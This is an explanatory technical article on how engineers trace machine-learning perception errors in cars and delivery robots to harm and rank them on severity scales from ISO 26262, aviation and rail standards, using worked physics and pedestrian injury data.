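# Severity classes in the assurance of machine learning for vehicles and robots

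## What severity classes are and why assurance uses them

A severity class ranks how badly a failure could hurt someone. Engineers who have to show that a car, an aircraft or a robot is acceptably safe assign a class to each dangerous failure. The class determines how carefully they must build and test the part involved, and what protection they must put around it. Machine learning complicates this practice, partly because the same trained model can be used in machines whose failures have very different consequences.

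Take two such machines. One is a driverless car of 1,800 kg that travels through a city at 50 km/h. The other is an indoor delivery robot of 40 kg that moves at 1 m/s, a slow walking pace. Both carry the same learned person detector, a neural network that takes in camera images and outputs the positions of people. Suppose that in each machine the detector misses a person standing straight ahead, and that the machine drives on at full speed. Its kinetic energy at impact is half its mass times the square of its speed:

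- Car: ½ × 1,800 kg × (13.9 m/s)² ≈ 174,000 J, or 174 kJ
- Robot: ½ × 40 kg × (1 m/s)² = 20 J

The car has close to 8,700 times the robot's kinetic energy. Its greater mass contributes a factor of 45, and its higher speed, which is squared, contributes a factor of about 193. The car would gain its energy in a fall of almost 10 metres, and the robot would gain its own in a fall of 5 centimetres.

The collision transfers only part of this energy to the person. A rough model assumes that a 75 kg person and the machine move together after the impact. By conservation of momentum, the car then suddenly increases the person's speed by 13.3 m/s (48 km/h), and the robot increases it by 0.35 m/s. The car's impact can easily kill. The robot's is mostly a knock on the shin, though a frail person might fall and break a bone. The energy figure therefore ranks the two machines but does not determine the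 robot's class.

### From a model's error to an injury

From here on, *harm* means physical injury or damage to people's health. Standards differ on what else it includes. ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), a guide for people who write safety standards, also counts damage to property or the environment. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koopman and Widen, 2024) compares three vehicle standards and finds a similar difference. ISO 26262, the functional-safety standard for road vehicles, covers only injury to people, while UL 4600, a standard for autonomous vehicles, uses a broader concept of loss that includes property and animals.

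A *hazard* is a state or behaviour of the system that can lead to harm in some situation. Hazards are defined for the whole machine, so when the detector misses a person in the car's path, the hazard is the car's failure to brake rather than the miss itself. ISO 26262 covers only hazards caused by malfunctioning behaviour, meaning a departure from what the designers intended. A detector that works exactly as its developers built it and still misses someone does not fit this definition well. The companion standard ISO 21448 covers such cases with the term "functional insufficiency", which refers to technical limitations that lead to hazardous behaviour when some circumstance triggers them. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (Khlaaf, 2023) makes the more general point that a system can fully meet its makers' intent and still hurt people, so conforming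 to a specification is not enough to make it safe.

A hazard can harm people only in certain situations. For example, a car that will not brake for people is harmless on an empty road. ISO 26262 calls the combination of hazard and situation a *hazardous event*, and *severity* is an estimate of how much harm people could suffer in that event. *Risk* combines the severity of harm with its probability, so how often the event happens affects risk but not severity. ISO/IEC's guide divides the probability into people's exposure to the hazard, the occurrence of the hazardous event, and the chance of avoiding or limiting the harm. A pedestrian can usually step away from a robot moving at 1 m/s but rarely from a car moving at 50 km/h, so the two machines differ in the chance of avoiding harm as well as in the force of impact. According to the risk lexicon of OPSS, the British product-safety regulator,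 a risk may come from a high level of hazard or from a high likelihood of harm, and the difference can matter for how people manage it.

Engineers use the risk to derive an *integrity level*, a grade of required rigour. Cars have four, the automotive safety integrity levels (ASILs), whose requirements range from least stringent at level A to most stringent at level D, according to ISO's *Road vehicles* (2018), the vocabulary of ISO 26262. *Methods and Tools for the Engineering and Assurance of Safe Autonomous Systems* (Troubitsyna, Alvarez and colleagues, 2024) summarises a 2024 seminar of safety engineers and machine-learning researchers. Participants said that integrity includes an acceptable rate of dangerous hardware failures, a low enough probability of dangerous design flaws, and fitness for the application.

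*Assurance* is the work of building justified confidence that the system is acceptably safe. It usually produces a safety case, which *Mind the Gaps* (Burton, Habli and colleagues, 2019) describes as an evidence-based justification of claims about a system's safety for a given function and operating context.

| Link in the chain | Example car | Example robot |
|---|---|---|
| Model error | Detector misses a person | Detector misses a person |
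| Hazard | Car does not brake for a person in its path | Robot does not stop for a person in its path |
| Situation | Person crosses a street; car at 50 km/h | Person stands in a corridor; robot at 1 m/s |
| Energy at impact | 174 kJ | 20 J |
| Credible harm | Death | Bruise, or an injury from a fall |

The model error is the same in both columns, so the severity class must belong to the event at the end of the chain rather than to the model. Reliability engineers apply the same reasoning to much simpler parts. The entry on failure modes in IADC Lexicon's *Random Failure*, a glossary from the drilling industry, gives the example of a valve that fails to close, which is dangerous only if the valve belongs to a safety system that must close it on demand. Troubitsyna and colleagues call a "safety metric" for a machine-learning component a contradiction in terms, because only the system can be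 safe or unsafe. A component can have performance figures, such as the share of people it misses, but someone then has to work out what those figures mean for the car or robot.

### "Lethal" and "nuisance"

"Lethal failure" and "nuisance failure" are plain names for the two ends of the severity scale, but no standard uses them as classes. A failure is lethal if its worst credible outcome is death. Standards use labels such as S3 (cars) or catastrophic (aircraft) for this outcome. A nuisance failure causes delay, discomfort or loss of service but injures nobody. For example, if the robot's detector mistakes a coat stand for a person, the robot stops and delivers a parcel late. Much of the scale lies between these ends, probably including the robot's collision with a frail person.

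Many systems include a run-time monitor, a separate function that checks the model or its inputs during operation and triggers a protective action when something looks wrong. Engineers also use the word "nuisance" for alarms that the monitor raises when the model was right. *Incorporating Failure of Machine Learning in Dynamic Probabilistic Safety Assurance* (2025) reports such alarms, though it doesn't use the word. In some runs of its experiments, a monitor named SafeML flagged traffic signs that the classifier had read correctly. The system then moved to its most conservative state, a fallback that the paper describes as non-disruptive.

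A nuisance alarm can cause more than a nuisance failure, because the severity class depends on what the machine's reaction does to people, not on why it reacted. Koopman and Widen report that emergency services in San Francisco logged at least 55 incidents of robotaxis interfering with their work, a count that later rose to 74. Some robotaxis had immobilised themselves to avoid a crash. Nobody definitively showed that any incident had harmed a person, but a car stopped in front of a fire engine delays help for somebody else.

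Koopman and Widen use cases like this to criticize severity itself, because ranking one event at a time can understate the importance of events that matter as part of a pattern. An engineer can handle the fire-engine case within the usual method by adding "emergency vehicle behind" to the list of situations and ranking that event higher. The same fix does not work for another of their examples, a hypothetical technology that halves total road deaths but doubles pedestrian deaths. Every death already has the top severity class, and the objection is about who dies. Severity classes don't measure that, so a safety case has to deal with it separately.

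### How a learned component fails

Safety engineers distinguish random failures from systematic ones. EEMUA's *Random Hardware Failure*, a glossary entry from an industrial users' association, defines random hardware failures as those that occur at a random time and result from degradation of the hardware. Electropedia's *systematic failure* (2014), an entry in the IEC's online vocabulary, describes a systematic failure as having a fixed cause that only a change to the design, manufacturing process, procedures or documentation can remove. Replacing a worn relay with a new one of the same type fixes the fault, but a new copy of the person detector misses exactly the people the old copy missed, as does a second copy running alongside it on the same image.

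Ordinary software also fails systematically. Khlaaf's example is a race condition, in which two threads of a program wrongly access the same variable at the same time. But developers of a learned component expect errors to remain. A bug in braking code is a departure from the specification, and a programmer who finds it can repair it. Training a detector, by contrast, means fitting a function to examples in the hope that it also works on new images. Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, explains that it often works imperfectly because developers do not know the true relation between inputs and correct outputs, and their data are only a sample. A detector that misses one person in a thousand may be very good and contain no bug that a debugger would find.

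Which people it misses depends on the input. Pai, who works at NASA's Ames Research Center, treats a trained model that no longer learns as a fixed function *f*. The same input always produces the same output, right or wrong. He can still define a probability of failure, as the frequency with which the wrongly handled inputs turn up:

$$\Pr(\text{failure}) = \sum_{x} \mathbf{1}_f(x)\,\Pr(x)$$

Here $\mathbf{1}_f(x)$ equals 1 if the model gets input *x* wrong and 0 if it gets it right, and $\Pr(x)$ is how often *x* occurs in service. All the chance in this formula comes from the surroundings, not the model. Koopman and Widen describe a detector whose training data held too few people in yellow clothing, so that it might not recognise a construction worker in yellow as a person. To illustrate with invented numbers, if the detector missed everyone in yellow and nobody else, the same model with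 the same parameters would miss 0.2% of people on streets where one person in 500 wears yellow, and 50% beside a road-works site where half the people do.

Such errors can look random to an observer even when they are deterministic. Burton and colleagues give the example of a detector that puts the probability of a pedestrian at 83% in one video frame and 26% in the next, where it rates a road sign as more likely. The two frames look the same to a human but differ in their pixels, and replaying them to the same fixed model would reproduce the result.

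There is disagreement over whether engineers should assign a failure probability to a learned component at all. Khlaaf objects that methods built on random hardware failure do not reveal the design problems behind systematic failures, and that measuring software safety through random failures is technically infeasible. Pai notes that current aviation guidance mostly avoids failure probabilities for software, but he expects regulators to require them for learned components. The two positions are closer than they seem, because Pai's figure has nothing to do with wear and holds only for the mix of inputs used to calculate it. He therefore wants that mix and the system's intended operating conditions described carefully. As the road-works example shows, the figure can be badly misleading in other conditions. Khlaaf also describes machine-learning models as non-deterministic, but Pai's account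 seems better for a detector that has stopped learning.

Learned components share some problems with older systems. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) recalls that those systems also misbehaved in seemingly magical ways, for instance when cosmic rays flipped bits in memory. The paper adds that knowing for certain that a component works correctly does not establish that the system around it is safe. Standards are moving towards treating learned components as a special case of software. IEC 61508 is the general functional-safety standard from which ISO 26262 derives. A draft of the next edition of IEC 61508, put online by the British standards body BSI, sorts artificial intelligence into technology classes and attaches extra requirements to one of them. The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* gives early 2027 as the expected date for that edition.

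### Why engineers classify

Evidence is expensive to gather. If a team relies on testing alone, demonstrating a failure rate ten times lower takes roughly ten times as many hours without a failure. Nobody can afford the top level of evidence for every function of a machine, so engineers gather the most evidence where the harm would be greatest. Aviation does this explicitly. Pai explains that the more severe a failure's effect, the more rigorous development must be and the lower the tolerated probability of failure. A "minor" failure, which causes passengers some discomfort or slightly more work for the crew, may occur once in a thousand flight hours. A company that required the same evidence for the delivery robot as for the car would either spend a great deal to prevent bruises from the robot or put lives at risk with the car.

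Another reason to begin with severity is that engineers can estimate it without knowing how a learned component produces its output. Troubitsyna and colleagues report that engineers have well-tested theories of how conventional hardware and software fail, but no comparably strong theory yet for learned models. Engineers can still estimate the severity of a collision from the machine's mass and speed and from who is likely to be in the way.

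Engineers first trace each model error to its effect on people. They then assign that effect a severity class and derive the integrity level that the function needs, which limits what they may leave to the model. Next, they set the tests and run-time monitors to match that level. Once the machine is in service, they compare the severity classes with what happens.

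## Tracing a model's error to harm or inconvenience

A person detector sends its output to a tracker, which links detections from successive images into a path for each person. A planner uses those paths to choose a speed and a route, and a controller turns the plan into braking and steering. *The Safety of Autonomy* (McDermid, Calinescu and colleagues, 2024) describes this sequence as a loop in which the machine senses, understands, decides and acts, and its action changes what it senses next. An error in the detector's output can disappear or get worse at any of these steps.

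### Errors, failures and hazardous events

*Strategy to Increase the Safety of a DNN-based Perception for HAD Systems* (Sämann, Schlicht and Hüger, 2020) distinguishes errors from failures. An *error* is a measurable malfunction of the neural network, such as not detecting a person. A *failure* is a malfunction of the whole vehicle, such as braking for no reason, and many errors never lead to one.

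Severity belongs to a failure in a particular situation (the hazardous event), so one error can have several ranks. Antonante, Veer and colleagues (2023), in *Task-Aware Risk Estimation of Perception Failures for Autonomous Vehicles*, give the example of a self-driving car that fails to detect another car. If the planned route crosses the other car's path, the two will probably collide. If the route leads elsewhere, the miss has no consequence. Their measure of the risk that an error adds is

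$$\Pr(B > \theta \mid A \le \theta)$$

Here *A* is the danger of the current plan in the scene as the car perceives it, *B* is the danger of the same plan in a plausible corrected scene, and *θ* is the highest acceptable danger. The probability is large when a plan that is acceptable in the perceived scene is dangerous in the corrected one. Nobody can calculate it from the detector's output alone, because it also depends on the plan and on how other people are likely to move. The place matters too. McDermid and colleagues point out that a humanoid robot in a retirement home may have different hazards from a physically identical one in a factory.

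The usual accuracy scores ignore the consequences of an error. Kaul, Bultmann and colleagues (2026) write in *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving* that missing a parked car 50 m away in the next lane lowers a detector's recall as much as missing a car 10 m ahead on a collision course. They ran three detection pipelines on two public driving datasets and calculated how much braking or steering each error would require. Between 65% and 93% of the errors fell below their thresholds for a critical error. The true share of unimportant errors may be higher, because their test for a possible collision ignores lanes. On one dataset, about 90% of the missed cars that seemed to need critical braking were not in the vehicle's path.

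### From each error to the machine's behaviour

The effect of a missed detection depends on how long it lasts. Kaul and colleagues calculate the constant braking that a vehicle needs once it can react. For a person standing still, their equations reduce to

$$a = \frac{v^2}{2\,(R - v\,t)}$$

where *v* is the vehicle's speed, *R* is the distance to the person when the detector finally reports them, and *t* is the reaction time, which they set at 0.3 s. Suppose that the example car approaches a person 40 m ahead at 50 km/h. If the detector reports the person immediately, the car needs to brake at 2.7 m/s². If the detector misses them for one second, the car must brake at 4.4 m/s², which is hard but still stops it in time. After a two-second miss, even 10 m/s², roughly the physical limit, leaves an impact at 20 km/h. If the miss never ends, the impact is at 50 km/h.

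The software that uses a detector's output can make a brief missed detection more harmful. *Failure Analysis of Safety Controllers in Autonomous Vehicles Under Object-Based LiDAR Attacks* (2025) describes simulated highway driving in which the vehicle ahead disappeared from perception for more than 0.4 s. When it reappeared, the controller treated it as a new object and began braking 0.6 s late on average, and 27.3% of the runs ended in a collision. An attack on the laser sensor caused the disappearance, but a natural miss of the same length should have much the same effect on the controller.

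A false detection makes the machine brake, stop or swerve when nothing is there. A tracker can remove one that lasts for a single image, but some last much longer. In one recording that Kaul and colleagues examined, a phantom object stayed about 20 m ahead of the car for 19 seconds. The braking required never exceeded 1.6 m/s² but added up to a speed loss of 26 km/h. Their score for false detections multiplies average braking by duration, so it can rate a long, gentle slowdown as more severe than a short, hard one. This makes sense for measuring lost time, but short, hard braking is worse for a driver close behind.

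A wrong class matters if the planner treats it differently from the right one. If the detector labels a person as a post, the planner may predict that they will stay still and so leave them too little room. If the detector places a person on the pavement when they are in the lane, the car behaves as if the detector had missed them. The opposite error has the effect of a false detection. A wrong size mainly changes how much room the planner leaves.

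When the model's output is late, the car or robot travels further before it can react, in proportion to its speed. Each tenth of a second of delay adds 1.4 m for the car and 10 cm for the robot.

A wrong confidence value affects the machine's behaviour only through the software that uses it. Detectors attach a confidence value to each detection, and Burton (2022), in *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning*, explains that about 80% of detections with a confidence of 0.8 should be correct. Later software usually discards detections below some threshold, so a confidence that is too low can make the machine ignore a real person, and one that is too high can make it react to an object that isn't there.

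Engineers also need to know when they can stop tracing an error. *SoK* (2025), a survey of attacks on the sensors of self-driving vehicles, gives rules that also apply to ordinary errors. An error reaches the planner only if it changes something the planner uses, such as the existence, position or class of an obstacle. A planning error reaches the physical world only if it changes the commanded motion and no later control or safety override cancels it. The analyst also notes whether the loop damps, preserves or amplifies the error.

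Some researchers now measure errors by their effect on the machine's motion. *Check Your Blind Spots* (2026) compares perception pipelines over 465 simulated drives each, counting how often the vehicle failed to brake when it had to and how often it braked hard unnecessarily. Collisions that braking could have prevented occurred in only 0.4% to 1.7% of the drives, too few to distinguish the pipelines well. Braking errors were easier to compare, but they do not always lead to harm, and the paper presents its results as a measure of braking behaviour rather than of driving safety.

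### Working down from functions and up from components

Functional hazard assessment (FHA) starts with the machine's intended functions. *Functional Hazard Assessment* (2015), an aviation manual, requires only a description of the system's high-level functions, so a team can begin before it has chosen a detector. According to *EASA Aircraft Certification CS-25*, by the training company Sofema Online, the team identifies the hazards and their effects for each function and combination of functions, assesses how severe those effects are, and specifies safety objectives.

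For both example machines, one function is "slow or stop for people in the path". It can fail in several ways:

- The machine does not slow down for a person.
- It slows down too late or too little.
- It slows down or stops when nobody is there.

For each of these, the team describes what happens to people in the places where the machine will operate, and ranks the result. The ranks still hold if the team later replaces the detector, because this analysis does not involve it.

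Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) starts with the parts. The team lists each component, the ways it can fail, and the effect of each failure on the next component, on the machine and finally on people. It also records causes and existing protections. A row for the car's detector might read as follows:

1. **Failure mode:** the detector misses people in yellow clothing during the whole approach.
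2. **Effect on the tracker:** it creates no path for the person.
3. **Effect on the car:** the planner keeps the speed at 50 km/h.
4. **Effect on people:** the car hits a road worker, who may die.
5. **Cause:** the training data contain too few people in yellow.

This level of detail requires knowing the actual components. For designs at an earlier stage, *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)* (Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) recommends a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), in which a team applies a fixed list of guidewords to each part of the design. For a perception component, "less" means it detects fewer objects than are present, "part of" means it detects only part of an object, and "other than" means it assigns the wrong class. SACE suggests adding "intermittent", for detections that come and go, and "erroneous but credible",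 for wrong but believable information. Such errors deserve particular attention because a plausibility check will probably miss them.

Analysts can use each direction to check the other. Every FMEA row that ends in harm should lead to a hazard already in the FHA. If a row ends with the car stopped in a fast lane and the FHA covers only failures to stop, the FHA is incomplete. In aviation, *AC 25.1309-1B*, guidance from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), covers failures of functions at both the airplane and system levels, as well as failures of the equipment itself.

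### Harm without a faulty component

FMEA can easily overlook harm that occurs although every part meets its specification, because each of its rows starts with something that has failed. Systems-theoretic process analysis (STPA), a method that Nancy Leveson developed, starts with control instead. As *RL-STPA* (2026) explains, it treats accidents as the result of inadequate control rather than as chains of component failures. The method has five steps, shown here for the example car:

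1. Define the losses, the hazards and the boundary of the system. The loss is a death or injury, and the hazard is that the car approaches a person without enough distance to stop.
2. Draw the control structure. The planner sends commands to the brakes, and the detector, tracker and wheel sensors send information back.
3. Find the unsafe control actions. The planner might not brake, brake too late, release the brakes too early, or brake hard with a motorcyclist close behind.
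4. Find scenarios that explain why each unsafe action could happen.
5. Turn the results into safety requirements.

*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) defines an STPA hazard as a system state that leads to a loss under worst-case environmental conditions. A car that cannot stop in time is therefore hazardous even if the road is usually empty.

For step 4, suppose that the tracker deletes a person after 0.4 s without a detection and accepts a new person only after three detections in a row. Both rules are sensible because they remove old tracks and brief false detections. A pedestrian walks behind a parked van for half a second and comes out in front of the car. The detector finds them in every image where they are visible, but at ten images per second the tracker needs about 0.3 s to accept them again, and the car travels 4.2 m in that time. No component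 has failed, so the remedy is a new requirement, for example that the car slows down when it loses track of a person near its path.

*Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support* (2026) notes that analysts often consider the causes STPA finds to be a superset of those from classical reliability methods. FMEA is still useful because it goes through the design part by part and records what would detect each fault, which teams need to know later when they design monitors.

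### What the versions for machine learning add

Learned components can also fail because of how developers make them. *Introducing The ML FMEA*, by Schmitt, Seifert and colleagues, therefore applies FMEA to the development process rather than to the finished model. The method, which comes from the self-driving truck developer Torc, divides development into eleven steps, from requesting data to analysing feedback from the deployed model, and lists ways each step can go wrong. For example, if data collection takes too long, developers may train a model on images from the wrong season. To guard against this, the paper suggests putting limits on season, place or weather in the data request.

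The team rates each failure for severity, for how often it occurs and for how hard it is to detect, then multiplies the three ratings to get a risk priority number. This number can be lower for a deadly failure than for a trivial one. On scales from 1 to 10, a deadly failure rated 10 for severity, 1 for occurrence and 2 for detection scores 20, while a trivial one rated 2, 6 and 5 scores 60. Teams therefore also need to look at the severity ratings separately.

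Torc's template comes with failure modes, causes and protections filled in. Each team has to complete the columns for severity and the effect on the larger system for its own machine, as in an ordinary process FMEA. The failure mode "too few people in yellow" would have the same causes and protections for the car and the robot, but different effects. Schmitt and colleagues have not yet demonstrated the method on a real project and leave worked examples to a later publication.

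Burton's causal model runs from development to the output of the learned component. A cause, such as a gap in the training data, produces an *insufficiency*, a lasting weakness in the model. A particular input then triggers an error, which becomes a safety-related failure unless post-processing software catches or corrects it. Burton thus uses "failure" for the model together with its post-processing, while Sämann and colleagues use it for the whole vehicle.

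He applies the model to a pedestrian detector in a table, part of which reads, in slightly simplified terms:

| Error | Insufficiency | Cause | Measure in development | Measure in operation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed detection | Poor generalisation | Incomplete specification | Balanced training set | Comparison with other sensor data |
| Missed detection | Poor robustness | Sensitivity to small changes in the input | Training on manipulated images | Proof that small changes cannot alter the output |
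| False detection | Poor generalisation | Inputs differ from the training data | None | Detection of unfamiliar inputs |
| Wrong class | Unreliable confidence | Uncalibrated confidence values | Rescaling of the values | None |

A team can use the table to match protections to errors. Post-processing can check a false detection for signs such as an impossible size or movement, but a missed person leaves nothing in the output to check. Burton argues that missed detections may therefore be harder to catch, and also more critical, so it can make sense to train a model to miss fewer people even if it produces some sporadic false detections. He also notes that long runs of errors may be harder to catch than scattered ones.

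Burton's table has no severity column because his analysis starts from safety requirements already derived for the machine. The hazard steps in SACE, from the University of York, cover that earlier step. Hawkins and colleagues describe each hazardous scenario as a combination of what the machine is doing, the state of its surroundings, and the decision it takes. For example, a robot is following a planned path, an object is in that path, and the robot keeps its speed and direction.

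To find these scenarios, the team goes through a task step by step and marks each point where the machine chooses an action. A robot with an object ahead can continue, slow down, go around, or stop and wait. The team combines each option with the real state of the world and with the machine's internal picture of it, which Hawkins and colleagues call the belief state. If an object is present and the robot continues, they collide, whether or not the object is in the robot's belief state.

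For this reason, Hawkins and colleagues treat the belief state only as a possible cause of the final hazardous scenario, not as part of it. Missed detections, planning mistakes and late outputs can all produce the same scenario, so the team has to judge its severity only once. The team then asks what could change the outcome. For example, a robot collision that might bruise or cut an adult could break a small child's bones. Finally, the team checks for overlooked scenarios with an independent expert or a simulation.

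### The two machines in one table

The table below applies these methods to the example car and robot. Each row describes one event, either hazardous or harmless. For late output, the assumed delay is 0.6 s on top of the normal 0.3 s reaction time, and the assumed braking is 10 m/s² for the car and 1 m/s² for the robot.

| Error | Machine | Behaviour | Situation | Credible outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
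| Missed detection | Car | Keeps its speed | Person crosses ahead | Death |
| Missed detection | Car | Keeps its speed | Person stays on the pavement | None |
| Missed detection | Robot | Keeps its speed | Healthy adult stands in a corridor | Bruise |
| Missed detection | Robot | Keeps its speed | Small child stands in a corridor | Broken bone |
| False detection | Car | Brakes hard | Nobody is behind | Delay and discomfort |
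| False detection | Car | Brakes hard | Motorcyclist is close behind | Death |
| False detection | Robot | Stops | Corridor is quiet | Late parcel |
| False detection | Robot | Stops | People are leaving through a narrow exit in a fire | Injury from delayed escape |
| Wrong class (person as post) | Car | Passes close by without slowing | Person steps into the road | Death |
| Wrong class (person as post) | Robot | Passes close by | Person steps sideways | Bruise |
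| Wrong position (1 m to the side) | Car | Keeps its speed | Person is in the lane | Death |
| Wrong position (1 m to the side) | Robot | Leaves too little room | Person stands still | Bruise |
| Late output | Car | Brakes 0.6 s late | Person steps out 15 m ahead | Death |
| Late output | Robot | Stops 0.6 m further on | Person stands 2 m ahead | Person is startled |
| Confidence too low | Both | As for a missed detection | As above | As above |
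| Confidence too high | Both | As for a false detection | As above | As above |

Late output is lethal in the car but only a nuisance in the robot. The car stops 1.2 m before the person when the output is on time, but hits them at 43 km/h when it is late. With the delay, the robot still stops before reaching the person, but 0.6 m away instead of 1.2 m. This holds only for the distance in the table. If the person stood 1 m ahead, the late robot would hit them at about 0.9 m/s and injure them.

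The severity of a false detection depends on the situation. If a car on an empty road brakes for an object that is not there, its passengers lose a few seconds. If a motorcyclist is close behind, the same braking can kill the rider.

### Common mistakes and how to spot them

Ranking a failure by the model's accuracy is a mistake. A hazard analysis that does this gives "the detector" a single severity, justified by its recall or precision, and has no column for the situation. Figures from Kaul and colleagues show how badly accuracy can mislead. On cars in one dataset, the BEVFusion pipeline produced about 7,300 missed and false objects, and the older AB3DMOT pipeline about 39,500. Yet BEVFusion had 919 misses above the critical threshold and AB3DMOT only 696, because nearly all of AB3DMOT's surplus consisted of false detections. The order can therefore reverse when a team looks at consequences,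 although these counts don't prove that AB3DMOT is safer, because they include many objects outside the vehicle's path and depend on a shared confidence threshold.

Teams also stop tracing at the first effect. A reliable sign of this is an "effect" column with no mention of people, which only repeats the error in other words, for example "pedestrian not detected" or "object list incomplete". Several entries in Torc's ML FMEA end with "poor model performance" or "biased or incorrect models". Such entries help improve a development process, but nobody can judge their severity until someone adds what the machine does next and who gets hurt.

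The third mistake is to leave out what the machine does after a false detection. The table row then reads "no safety effect" or "vehicle stops safely", without mentioning who is nearby. Kaul and colleagues come close to this mistake when they write that a false detection with little time to collision leads to unnecessary braking, "not real danger". Hawkins and colleagues disagree. In their example, a car stops at a roundabout for a cyclist who isn't there, and the driver behind runs into it. They expect this to be less severe than hitting a cyclist, but still count it as hazardous. However, the extract they print from their table for the robot has no row for detecting an object that isn't there. A team that uses the extract as a template would have to add that row.

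## Assigning a severity class in cars, aircraft and trains

Once a team has traced an error to its effect on people, it ranks that effect on its industry's severity scale. An accident that kills one person ranks at the top of the scale for cars, but second from the top of the scales for aircraft and trains.

### The wording of the three scales

ISO 26262 has four severity classes for road vehicles. They are based on the Abbreviated Injury Scale (AIS), which doctors and crash researchers use to grade a single injury by its threat to life: 1 is minor, 2 moderate, 3 serious, 4 severe, 5 critical and 6 practically unsurvivable. An annex to the standard gives guide values for matching the classes to AIS grades.

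| Class | Wording | Guide value |
|---|---|---|
| S0 | No injuries | At most a 10% chance of any injury |
| S1 | Light and moderate injuries | More than a 10% chance of AIS 1 or higher |
| S2 | Severe and life-threatening injuries, survival probable | More than a 10% chance of AIS 3 or higher |
| S3 | Life-threatening injuries, survival uncertain, or fatal injuries | More than a 10% chance of AIS 5 or higher |

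An event belongs to the highest class whose guide value it meets. A one-in-ten chance of a critical injury is therefore enough for S3, even if the victim would probably survive. Lindland (2023), in *Hazard Analysis and Risk Assessment (HARA)*, an article for vehicle engineers, matches the scales more simply, with minor and moderate injuries as S1, serious and severe ones as S2, and critical and fatal ones as S3. This works for an injury that has already happened, but a hazard analyst ranks an event that could end in several ways and so needs the probabilities too.

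Aviation has five classes, which engineers call failure conditions. *Estimating the Brittleness of AI* (2020) lists them as catastrophic, hazardous, major, minor and no effect. The FAA's guidance on aircraft systems defines them roughly as follows.

| Failure condition | Aircraft and crew | Passengers |
|---|---|---|
| No effect | No loss of safety, no extra work for the crew | Inconvenience at most |
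| Minor | Slightly smaller safety margin, slightly more work | Some discomfort |
| Major | Significantly smaller safety margin, significantly more work | Distress, possibly injuries |
| Hazardous | Large loss of safety margin, or a crew too overloaded to rely on | Serious or fatal injury to a few people |
| Catastrophic | Usually loss of the aircraft | Multiple deaths |

EN 50126 is the European railway standard for reliability, availability, maintainability and safety. Its 1999 edition describes four typical severity categories and leaves each railway authority to decide how many it uses and what each one means.

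| Category | People and environment | Service |
|---|---|---|
| Insignificant | Possible minor injury | Minor damage to a system |
| Marginal | Minor injury, or a significant threat to the environment | Severe damage to a system |
| Critical | One death or severe injury, or significant environmental damage | Loss of a major system |
| Catastrophic | Several deaths or severe injuries, or major environmental damage | None stated |

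The car scale rates how badly a person is hurt and has no higher class for a larger number of victims. A failure that kills one pedestrian and a failure that kills thirty bus passengers are both S3. The aviation and rail scales reserve their top class for accidents with several deaths, so a team moving from trains to cars cannot simply translate "critical" into the second-highest car class.

Aviation analysts also rank failures that hurt nobody. If a fault doubles the pilots' work during an approach, the flight may well land safely, but the crew has less capacity for the next problem. A driverless car has no crew, and ISO 26262 has no class for a reduced safety margin. If the car's detector fails on an empty street, an aviation analyst might still see a major loss of margin, but a car analyst would have to find a situation in which the same failure injures someone. Rail analysts also consider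 service, because EN 50126 covers availability as well as safety.

### Reading a class from crash data

A team can use data from real crashes to assign a severity class to a car hitting a pedestrian. Monfort and Mueller (2024), in *A modern injury risk curve for pedestrian injury in the United States*, analysed 202 crashes in which the front of a car, SUV or pickup hit a pedestrian aged 16 or over. For each crash they had medical records and an estimate of the impact speed. They fitted risk curves for at least a moderate injury (AIS 2), at least a serious injury (AIS 3), and death. The first two curves also count all deaths.

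For a pedestrian of average age and a vehicle of average front height, their formula for death is

$$\Pr(\text{death}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{\,3.280 - 0.123\,(v - 42.79)}}$$

where *v* is the impact speed in km/h. At 30 km/h this gives 0.8%, and at 50 km/h it gives 8.4%, about eleven times as much. The table shows these speeds together with two others from the example car: 20 km/h, the impact that remains after the detector misses a person for two seconds, and 43 km/h, the impact after a late output.

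| Impact speed | Moderate injury or worse | Serious injury or worse | Death |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 km/h | 23% | 7% | 0.2% |
| 30 km/h | 41% | 16% | 0.8% |
| 43 km/h | 67% | 39% | 4% |
| 50 km/h | 78% | 55% | 8% |

By the guide values, an impact at 20 km/h is S1 for this average pedestrian, because the chance of a serious injury is below 10%. An impact at 30 km/h is at least S2. The border between S2 and S3 is harder to find, because there is no separate curve for critical injuries. At 50 km/h, 8% of pedestrians die and some survivors have critical injuries, so the combined share is probably close to 10% or above.

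Individual risks differ widely from these averages. For a 75-year-old, the same formula with its age term gives a 19% risk of death at 50 km/h. The height of the vehicle's front edge also seems to affect the risk of death, which at 50 km/h is about 5% with the median passenger car in the sample and 22% with the median pickup. Neither effect on deaths is statistically significant in so small a sample, but greater height clearly raised the risk of serious injury.

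A team also has to choose a curve that fits its country and vehicle. Monfort and Mueller estimate that the risk of death reaches 10% at 50.3 km/h, slightly below the speed their rounded formula gives. They report that a German study put the 10% risk at 56 km/h and an older American study put it at 38.8 km/h. On the older American curve, the risk at 50 km/h is a little over 20%. Monfort and Mueller's separate curve for ordinary passenger cars is close to the German one, which suggests that much of the difference between the two countries comes from America's taller vehicles.

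These data have other limits. The two databases contained too many severe crashes, so the study weighted each case to match national statistics. Those statistics come from police reports, which miss some minor crashes, so the estimated risks at low speed are probably somewhat too high. The data also include no children under 16. Children are shorter, so the same bonnet hits them higher on the body, and a team whose car will drive past schools needs other evidence. The study's discussion mistakenly gives a 67% risk of serious injury at 49 km/h, while the results and the formula both give about 50%.

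### Two failures of the example car

In the first failure, the detector misses a pedestrian throughout the approach. The car never brakes, so it hits the person at 50 km/h. That impact is near the border of S3 for an average adult and well inside S3 for an older person. Since older people cross city streets every day, the class is S3.

In the second failure, the detector reports a person who isn't there, and the car makes an emergency stop with another car behind it. Suppose the second car is also doing 50 km/h, 10 m behind, and its driver needs 1.5 s to react. The example car brakes at 10 m/s² and stops in 9.6 m. The second car covers the 19.6 m to the stationary car in 1.4 s and hits it before the second driver has touched the brake. If the two cars have the same mass and move together after the impact, the speed of each changes by 25 km/h.

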